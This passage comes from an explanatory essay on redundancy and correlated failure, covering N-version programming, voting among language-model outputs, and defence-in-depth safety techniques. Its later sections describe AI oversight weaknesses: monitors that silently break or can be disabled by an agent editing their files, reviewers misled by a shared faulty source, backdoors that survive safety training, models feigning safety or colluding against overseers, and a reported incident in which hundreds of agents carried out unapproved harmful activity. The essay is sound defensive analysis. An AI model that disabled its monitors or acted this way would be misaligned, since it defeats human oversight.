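For example, suppose half of all inputs need long calculations and half need complicated logic. Method A produces programs that fail on 0.15% of the calculations and 0.05% of the logic, and method B produces programs with those rates swapped. Every program fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Two programs written with method A fail together on 1.25 inputs in a million, but a pair with one program from each method fails together on only 0.75 in a million.

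Mixing methods can be a good choice even if nobody knows which inputs each method is likely to fail on. Because (θ_A - θ_B)² is never negative, θ_A θ_B is never larger than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². The chance that both programs in a mixed pair fail together is therefore no higher than the average of the chances for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But if method A is much better than method B, two programs written with A may be the safest choice.

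In practice, it is hard to find methods that have different weaknesses. A different programming language won't help a programmer who forgets that an angle can be 180 degrees. It may be more effective to give the parts different information, as when an aircraft estimates its speed with instruments that rely on different physical principles, or to pair a complicated system with a backup simple enough to verify. Even then, engineers can't assume that the covariance is zero or negative, and confirming this for very rare failures would again take an impractical amount of testing.

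### Three programs or one good one?

Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. Among three randomly chosen programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, while the average single program fails on about 702. Majority voting therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be about 640.

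Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that diverse programs running in parallel were significantly better than even the best single programs of the time. Writing three programs costs much more than writing one, but Hatton found it cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. On Knight and Leveson's data, putting the extra effort into one average program instead would have to make it 19 times more reliable to match a vote among three.

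In *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini agreed that diverse programs are on average more reliable than a single one, but questioned Hatton's assumption about how much a two-out-of-three vote improves reliability. The computer scientist Lui Sha came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Hatton, arguing that developers with limited time and money should almost always concentrate on one program (recounted in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, 2009).

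In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight of the 27 programs failed no more than four times in the million tests, so each was safer alone than an average vote among three. But the worst program failed 9,656 times, and the initial 200 tests had not exposed its faults. Voting partly protects against having chosen a bad program. More testing could provide similar protection. About 82,000 tests without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, that a program was at least as good as the average vote. However, testers would have needed a reliable way to check the answers.

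Aircraft makers have also disagreed about whether to use diverse programs. Airbus used them in its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no reports of catastrophic failures from software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs. They considered this only weak evidence for diversity, since the individual programs may have been very reliable anyway.

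Language models have since made extra programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of a program from one specification. Lower costs strengthen the case for redundancy, but three programs that share most of their faults are still only slightly more reliable than one.

### Can an extra safeguard make a system less safe?

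In *Learning from Normal Accidents* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work to argue that redundancy can backfire. Extra safeguards make a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail. People may also take less care if they expect someone or something else to catch their mistakes. Managers may respond to the added safety by demanding faster production.

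Added complexity matters more when a system already has redundancy. In the earlier example with 5% of failures shared, a second part cuts failures per million trials from 1,000 to 51. The equipment that connects the two parts would have to cause about 950 new failures per million trials to cancel this benefit. A third part prevents only 0.9 more failures per million trials, so adding it makes the system less safe if it introduces even one new failure per million.

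Redundancy can introduce new failures, as it did on Ariane 5. The rocket's designers accepted an automatic shutdown after any error because they relied on the backup to take over. The Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to stop the processors "finally proved fatal", and that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates. It recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending such estimates.

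Reviewers would have to become much less vigilant to cancel the benefit of a first backup. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 1% of an AI agent's harmful actions. The operator adds a second reviewer, and both relax because they rely on each other. If their mistakes are independent, each would have to miss more than 10% before the pair missed more than the one careful reviewer did. If 20% of their misses are shared, that threshold falls to about 4.4%.

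Knight and Leveson describe proposals to accept less reliable programs because a vote among their outputs would make up for individual failures. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. That would be a reasonable way to save money if the programs failed independently, but dangerous if amateurs tend to make the same mistakes.

Sagan's point about production applies even if the redundancy works as intended. If a second part makes each trial 20 times safer, but the operator then runs 20 times as many trials a day, the chance of an irrecoverable failure that day is no lower than it was with one part.

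## How often do AI systems and their safeguards fail together?

Operators can add redundancy to an AI system by running several copies of a model, using models from other companies or combining safety techniques. How much protection this gives depends on how often the copies, models or techniques fail together.

### A million copies of one model

All copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them. Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. On average, one copy fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more copies failing on the same day is about one in nine million. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail at once, they all fail on one day in a million and none fail on the other days.

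The table adds two cases in between. In each row, failures happen only on bad days, and the average is still one a day.

| How often bad days come | Copies that fail on a bad day | Chance of any failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | About 1 | Almost 100% |
| One day in 100 | About 100 | 97% |
| One day in 1,000 | About 1,000 | 31% |
| One day in a million | 1 million | 0.04% |

The last row is by far the safest if a single failure would be irrecoverable for everyone, but it may be the worst if people can cope with a few failures and not with many at once. For example, a bank can reverse one mistaken payment a day, but a million in one day might ruin it. The last row is also the hardest to recognise from experience, because the operator has a 96% chance of seeing no failures for a century.

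Copies of an AI system that share a flaw will fail at the same time only if something triggers the flaw in all of them, such as a software update, a false news report that they all read, or a message that they pass to one another. If only a rare question triggers the flaw, the copies will fail at different times, as users happen to ask it.

AI agents can also go wrong in large groups. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites a 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

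### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies avoids flaws that are specific to one model. But the models may have been trained on largely the same data, and the same questions may be hard for all of them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They compared every pair among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public ranking called Helm, and every pair among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions from a ranking run by Hugging Face.

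Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree 33% of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and there the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

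Two otherwise unrelated models may agree on a wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer. The high agreement therefore doesn't prove that the models inherited their mistakes from shared training data. But for an operator who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, a shared mistake is just as bad whether it comes from a tempting answer or from shared training data.

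Suppose an operator accepts an answer whenever two models agree. Each question has three wrong options, and each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent and they pick wrong options at random, both are wrong on 1% of questions and they agree on a wrong answer to one question in 300. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer to one question in 167. If they are also both wrong on 5% of questions instead of 1%, this rises to one in 33.

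Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which many employers rely on AI. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each simulated firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model's ratings, about 20% got no interview. Some of that agreement is justified, because some applicants really are a poor fit for the job. But if the models make the same mistake about an applicant, applying to more firms won't help much.

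### Votes among AI-written programs

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting improves the reliability of computer programs, which agreement on wrong answers doesn't directly show. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among three or five of the rest.

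To separate the effect of voting from the quality of the programs, they calculated:

share of possible gain = (reliability of the vote - average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent - average reliability of its members)

A vote among five programs cut the average failure rate from 12% to 9%. This was 44% of the reduction that independent failures would have given, which implies that independence would have cut the rate to about 5%.

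The programs gained even less from voting if they had more in common.

| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Same style of instruction | 41% | 42% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |

Asking a model to be unconventional or to reason step by step did little to make its failures independent. Mixing models helped most. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs, but one pair of weaker models did worse with voting than without it.

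Failures were also more correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a bad sign for high-stakes systems, where operators may want redundancy mainly for unusual situations.

Counting shared failures may understate the problem, because programs that fail in different ways can have the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, the programs had to work out which values on a grid were connected, and 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the 34 had the same fault, which was that they relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of the values' positions.

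The study didn't include the largest models, and it left out problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs solved. However, contest problems have precise instructions and a single correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independent failures, since vague instructions would be another cause of shared mistakes.

### The same geometry mistake

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They asked for 69 programs based on the same missile-interceptor specification, each from a different combination of agent software, model and programming language. Of these, 48 passed the initial 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

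More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agent systems.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, if the points are close together but almost in a straight line, the circle through them is very large.

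Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173.

Voting was good at overruling that one bad program but poor at correcting the geometry mistake. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 68% never failed. The other groups failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419, because nearly all of these groups included at least two programs with the geometry mistake.

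Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among AI-written programs is a useful engineering strategy. Nogueira and colleagues are less enthusiastic and recommend testing the best single model before using several. In their study, GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while its best mixture with another model reached 0.97. The experiment by Ron and colleagues also supports that advice, since none of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex agent failed. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, voting mainly protects against having picked a very bad program.

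The studies disagree about whether better models will make voting more useful. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlap less with those of other models, perhaps because stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. Both results can be true, because the first concerns which wrong answer models choose and the second concerns which tests their programs fail. Still, an operator can't assume that upgrading every model in a vote will make the failures more independent.

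### Why did voting work for a million steps?

The most impressive success of voting used copies of a single model, which was the least effective kind of redundancy in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models had made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

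Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, as follows:

1. Ask for one move at a time. Each request contains the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no longer history.
2. Discard any answer that is unusually long or has the wrong format.
3. Keep asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that answers are independent and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for the vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, then:

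chance that the right answer wins = 1 / [1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k]

The next table applies this to a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves.

| Lead required | Chance of a mistake per move | Chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead makes a mistake about a thousand times less likely, so a long task needs only a slightly larger lead than a short one. The run finished without a mistake. By the 3/n rule, that result alone puts an upper bound of about one in 350,000 on the chance of a mistake per move after voting. The much lower figure of one in a billion assumes that errors are independent.

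It was reasonable to assume the errors were independent here because the model's mistakes were mostly random. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same sample of 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong in both runs. If its mistakes had come from fixed flaws, it would have repeated them. But a sample of that size could easily miss a few unusual moves. If the model had consistently got 100 of the million moves wrong, the sample would have had about a 37% chance of including none of them.

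A single such move would be enough to ruin the whole task. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one move, the right answer wins a vote that requires a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead cuts that chance to under 2%. In the full run, a few moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

Discarding overly long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though it barely changed the average error rate. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In long answers, the model's reasoning sometimes went in circles, and bad formatting was often a sign of the same problem.

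The puzzle also suited voting because each move was a small step with one correct answer, so a computer could compare votes exactly. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy instead of asking it to find one, and they could check sample moves in advance because they already knew the solution. Voting may work less well for long plans or judgements, where good answers can differ and the same misunderstanding can produce several bad ones.

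*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the result to using tiny steps and checking each one. It treats debates between models as a different problem, because a model can argue persuasively and confidently for a wrong answer. A vote among separate answers can correct one model's random error, but if the models have read one another's arguments first, they may all adopt that error.

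### Choosing models that fail differently

If some mixtures of models work better than others, operators need a way to find them. They could compare the models' past mistakes, but if failures are rare, there may be too few to compare. Tieman and Markou instead looked for clues in how models write.

Tieman and Markou collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions. For each pair of models, they used a compression program, which shrinks text by finding patterns in it, to measure how much structure the two models' answers shared. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share many patterns. The researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the answers to remove similarities due only to length or to how often each character appears.

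They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs of models whose writing shared less structure were less likely to give the same wrong answer, even after accounting for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was weak, averaging -0.22 (0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect negative one). It was about half as strong when they used two better methods of measuring similarity in meaning. Once they had accounted for structure, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes.

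Tieman and Markou also compared all 501,942 possible groups of five models. Under majority voting, the 200 groups with the most varied structure gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for equally capable groups chosen at random. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. When four of the five models had to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions, but their answers were no more accurate.

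Cutting wrong answers by a tenth is worthwhile if the operator is paying for five models anyway, but it is far less than the thousandfold improvements that very reliable systems would see if their failures were independent. Tieman and Markou think there is not much variety among the models to exploit, perhaps because developers use similar data, designs and training methods.

### Reviewers who read the same evidence

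Even models that reason differently will fail together if they all rely on the same false information. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a copy of a company's database, and three other models have to review the request. They all consult the same monitoring service, which wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy. All three may then approve the deletion, even if their reasoning is sound.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated decisions of this kind. In each case, the proposed action was unsafe and one source of evidence was faulty. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the reviewers approved.

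| Reviewers | Evidence | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | One shared source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three different models | One shared source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Three copies of one model | Three separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three different models | Three separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These figures don't show how real models behave. He and Yu programmed the probability that a faulty source would mislead each reviewer, and they excluded flaws shared by a whole family of models from this comparison. The comparison was therefore almost certain to show an effect from using separate sources and none from using different models. A real model might notice that a report looks implausible, or might misread a correct one. He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models, but leave the testing to others.

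The simulation still illustrates a mistake that designers could easily make, which is to add reviewers that all rely on the same source. Doing so slightly increased the share of unsafe actions that were approved. A single reviewer approved 96% of them, a majority vote among three approved 99.6%, and majority votes among five and seven approved all of them. Once the source is faulty, each reviewer is wrong much more than half the time, so a majority vote among more reviewers is more likely to be wrong.

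He and Yu suggest counting the smallest number of separate faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. If three reviewers each use a different source and all three must approve, the count is three. If the operator then adds two reviewers who use the first source but still requires only three approvals, the count falls to one, because a fault in that source could mislead three reviewers. Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can never increase the count.

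The count depends on knowing where the evidence comes from, because two services that look separate may read from the same database. It also treats all faults alike, even though three very common faults could be more dangerous than one extremely rare one.

### Can one model check another's work?

Many developers use one model to check the output of another, which helps only if the checker catches the first model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers, instead of the correct answers, to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstatement was often larger for models from the grader's own company. The grader also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked them down when they were right and it was wrong.

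This affects the large automated tests that developers use to look for rare failures. Developers can correct for a grader that misses half of all failures by doubling the upper bound on the failure rate, but only if the grader misses failures at random. If it misses nearly all failures of one kind, they may never discover those failures, however many tests they run.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula for different programming methods to a model that writes software and another that checks it. If the checker tends to miss flaws in the same situations in which the writer makes them, more flaws get through than if the two models failed independently.

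Testers can measure this by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. Suppose the writer makes a flaw in 1% of its programs, and the checker misses 10% of the flaws that testers plant. If the writer and checker failed independently, one program in 1,000 would have an undetected flaw. If the checker instead misses 40% of the writer's flaws, one program in 250 would have an undetected flaw.

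Buying the checker from a different company may not prevent shared failures. Ghanem notes that the two models may have learned from the same public code, descend from the same base model or use the same tools. A check that does not rely on a trained model, such as a mathematical proof or a program that looks for specific coding errors, is less likely to have the same blind spots. But it covers only the kinds of error it was built to find, and it won't help if the specification is wrong.

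There is good evidence that models doing the same job fail together, and that models are too lenient when they judge similar models. Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that models which write, defend and attack software will all fail on the same cases, but he says nobody has tested this directly.

### Do safety techniques fail under the same conditions?

AI developers often describe their approach to safety as defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards so that harm occurs only if they all fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail separately.

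If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

Even a little correlation between failures removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. Under the beta-factor model, if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and 5% of each one's failures are shared by all ten, they fail together about 0.5% of the time. That is half the failure rate of the single technique that fails 1% of the time, but 50 million times the rate expected if the failures were independent.

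Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than the supervisor.
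- Debate trains models to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

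For each technique, they judged whether seven conditions would create a significant chance of failure.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the costs of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be safe | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
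| AI systems work together against their overseers | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

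RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and RLHF is vulnerable to five of them. These three techniques are also the cheapest to add to existing models, but Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky.

Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous behaviour in new situations. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no clear weakness. But Dung and Mai warn that it would take substantial research to find out whether developers can combine Scientist AI with the usual way of training models.

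Some experimental evidence suggests that standard techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a "backdoor", which makes a model misbehave only when its instructions contain a trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training on deliberately difficult cases could all fail to remove it.

The table, however, rests on Dung and Mai's judgement rather than on experiments. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and some entries are debatable even by their own account. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write that the AIs working on different parts of a task might be prone to both. They also describe extreme abilities as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark.

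A list of shared weaknesses also can't show how often techniques would fail together, because that depends on how likely each condition is and how likely the techniques are to fail together when it arises. Suppose one condition has a 10% chance of arising. When it does, two techniques each fail half the time, independently of each other, and otherwise they never fail. Each technique then fails 5% of the time, and both fail 2.5% of the time, ten times as often as if their failures were fully independent. But ten such techniques would all fail only about one time in 10,000. If the condition instead made every technique fail, ten would be no better than one.

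Two techniques that share no listed weakness may still share one that nobody has thought of. Every technique depends on people to write the code correctly and on computers to run it. Dung and Mai also left out safety testing and the monitoring of models in use. They consider both promising additions because these methods work so differently from the seven techniques.

Developers can use this kind of analysis to decide which safeguard to add next. The most reliable one is not always the best choice, because it may fail in the same cases as the existing safeguard. Suppose the existing safeguard fails in 10% of cases. Adding one that fails in 5% of cases, all of them cases where the existing one also fails, would leave a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails in 20% of cases, independently of the existing one, would leave a 2% chance that both fail.

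## What does a fallback control add, and when does it fail too?

A second copy of an AI agent tends to make the same mistakes as the first. A fallback control only has to catch a failure before it does harm, so it can be much simpler than the system it protects and may share fewer of its flaws.

A fallback prevents harm only if it completes every step in a sequence. Suppose an agent tries to send a large payment to the wrong account. The fallback has to detect the mistake, decide to hold the payment rather than just record it, act before the bank completes the transfer, and hold the payment until someone has reviewed it. If the chances of completing these steps are 99%, 99%, 98% and 99.5%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the fallback fails about 4.4% of the time.

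The overall risk is:

P(harm) = P(main system fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the main system has failed)

Suppose an agent fails dangerously on one task in a thousand. A fallback that stops 99% of these failures reduces the rate of harm to one task in 100,000. If the fallback stops only 70% of them, harm occurs on 30 tasks in 100,000. At a million tasks a day, that is 300 harmful actions a day instead of ten.

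Both percentages can describe the same fallback if it catches planted mistakes more often than real ones, as a model that checks another's work does. The formula needs the figure for real failures, which is hard to get. By the 3/n rule, the fallback would have to stop about 300 real failures without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1%. Collecting that many failures takes longer when the agent is more reliable. An agent that fails on one task in a thousand would need about 300,000 tasks, while one that fails on one in a million would need about 300 million.

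### Faults that stay hidden until the fallback is needed

A rarely used backup can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed, like a spare tyre that has gone flat. Engineers therefore check backups at regular intervals and repair any faults they find, which they call proof testing.

Suppose that hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and that engineers test the fallback at intervals of T. At a time t after a test, the chance that the fallback is broken is 1 - e^(-λt), or roughly λt if that is small. The chance climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. If the main system is equally likely to fail at any time, the fallback's average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it does not work when needed, is halfway between:

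average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

The table applies this to an automatic shutdown that breaks once every ten years on average, so that λ is 0.1 a year.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the shutdown is broken |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.1% |
| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 10 years | 37% |

The last figure comes from the exact formula, because λT/2 is accurate only when λT is small.

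Very frequent tests can increase risk if the shutdown can't operate during them. If a test takes an hour, the best interval for this shutdown is about 17 days, which leaves it unavailable about 0.5% of the time. Operators can avoid the added risk from testing by pausing the main system during each test.

Incomplete tests are a bigger problem. If a monthly test can find only 90% of possible faults, the other 10% go undetected and accumulate. Over ten years, they raise the average chance that the shutdown is broken from 0.4% to about 5%, almost as high as with a complete test only once a year.

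An AI monitor can break without anyone noticing. After a software update, for example, it might lose access to some of an agent's logs and continue to report no problems. Operators can check for this by occasionally feeding it a known harmful action. The test should also confirm that the alarm reaches the person who is supposed to respond, since an alarm sent to an unread inbox doesn't prevent anything. Such a test may still miss an original design fault that only an unusual action would reveal.

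### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha favoured one good program over several diverse ones, but he also proposed a way to use a complex program that nobody can verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), he explains it using a slow sorting program that is simple enough to prove correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify.

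The fast program sorts the list first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then reads through the result to check the order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

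This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Answers are often harder to check. A flight computer may be unable to tell whether a command is the best one, or even a correct one. Sha's simplex architecture uses an easier test. It allows the complex controller's command only if the simple controller could still recover the aircraft afterward.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal control software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older rules can handle.

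In such a system, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch between them, that the simple part gets to run in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur.

All three requirements can be hard to meet with an AI agent. If the agent can edit the files that its monitor runs on, it can disable the monitor. A monitor that reviews actions once an hour is too slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. The hardest requirement may be defining the conditions from which recovery is possible. Engineers can calculate these for an aircraft from the laws of motion, but they have no similar way to calculate whether people could undo the effects of an email an agent is about to send.

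### When can engineers multiply the two probabilities?

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can each shut down its reactor alone. The primary system relies on about 100,000 lines of software and had a target of no more than one failure per thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

The same demands may be difficult for both systems, so their failures may be correlated. If each system fails on one demand in a thousand, both may therefore fail together on more than one in a million. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that engineers can still multiply if they replace the simple system's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect. A system is imperfect if there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

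Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The argument runs as follows:

1. Harm occurs only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance that both fail is therefore no higher than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, but that doesn't change whether B contains a fault.

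The two events in step 2 are therefore independent, and:

chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the chance that A fails on a demand, and p_B is the chance that B is imperfect. The bound is deliberately conservative because it allows for an imperfect B that fails whenever A does.

If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. That equals the risk with an ordinary fallback that misses 1% of failures at random, but the two fallbacks differ over many trials. Suppose an agent does a million tasks and fails dangerously on a thousand of them. A fallback that misses 1% at random lets through about ten of those failures and has a 99.995% chance of letting through at least one. A fallback with a 1% chance of being imperfect has a 99% chance of letting none through, but if it is imperfect, it could let through all thousand in the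 worst case. If one harmful action would be irrecoverable, the possibly perfect fallback is about a hundred times safer.

### How small can the product get?

The multiplication is exact only for someone who knows p_A and p_B. Safety assessors have to estimate them, and their doubts about A and B may have a common source. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, in which case B may be wrong too.

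Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common fault makes both systems useless. The bound becomes:

chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 - C) × p_A × p_B

They consider one in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for C. With p_A at one in a thousand and p_B at one in a hundred, the total is about two in 100,000. Improving both to one in 10,000 cuts their product a thousandfold, to one in 100 million, but only halves the total, because C does not change. Like the shared fraction β in the beta-factor model, C limits what further improvements can achieve.

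Assessors who don't want to choose a value for C can use a rule that Littlewood and Rushby quote as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the chance of both systems failing is below one in 100 million. The rule doesn't assume that their doubts are independent, but it leaves a 15% doubt about a system that may have to be almost perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to the remaining problem of dependence between assessors' beliefs, for a simple system that is "quasi-perfect".

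### A perfect monitor can watch for the wrong thing

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty. Other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks gave the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

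Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers had the warning computer ignore the device to avoid false alarms. They would have preferred a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks. It could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

False alarms can be dangerous too. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as specified, so a mathematical proof that it met its specification would not have helped.

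False alarms can also wear out the people who respond to them. Suppose an AI monitor raises a false alarm on one normal task in a thousand. If the agent fails on one task in a thousand, about half the alarms are real. If the agent fails on one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand is real, and a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may dismiss the real one too. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but the monitor and reviewer together may catch a much smaller share of the more reliable agent's failures.

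### Do AI monitors qualify?

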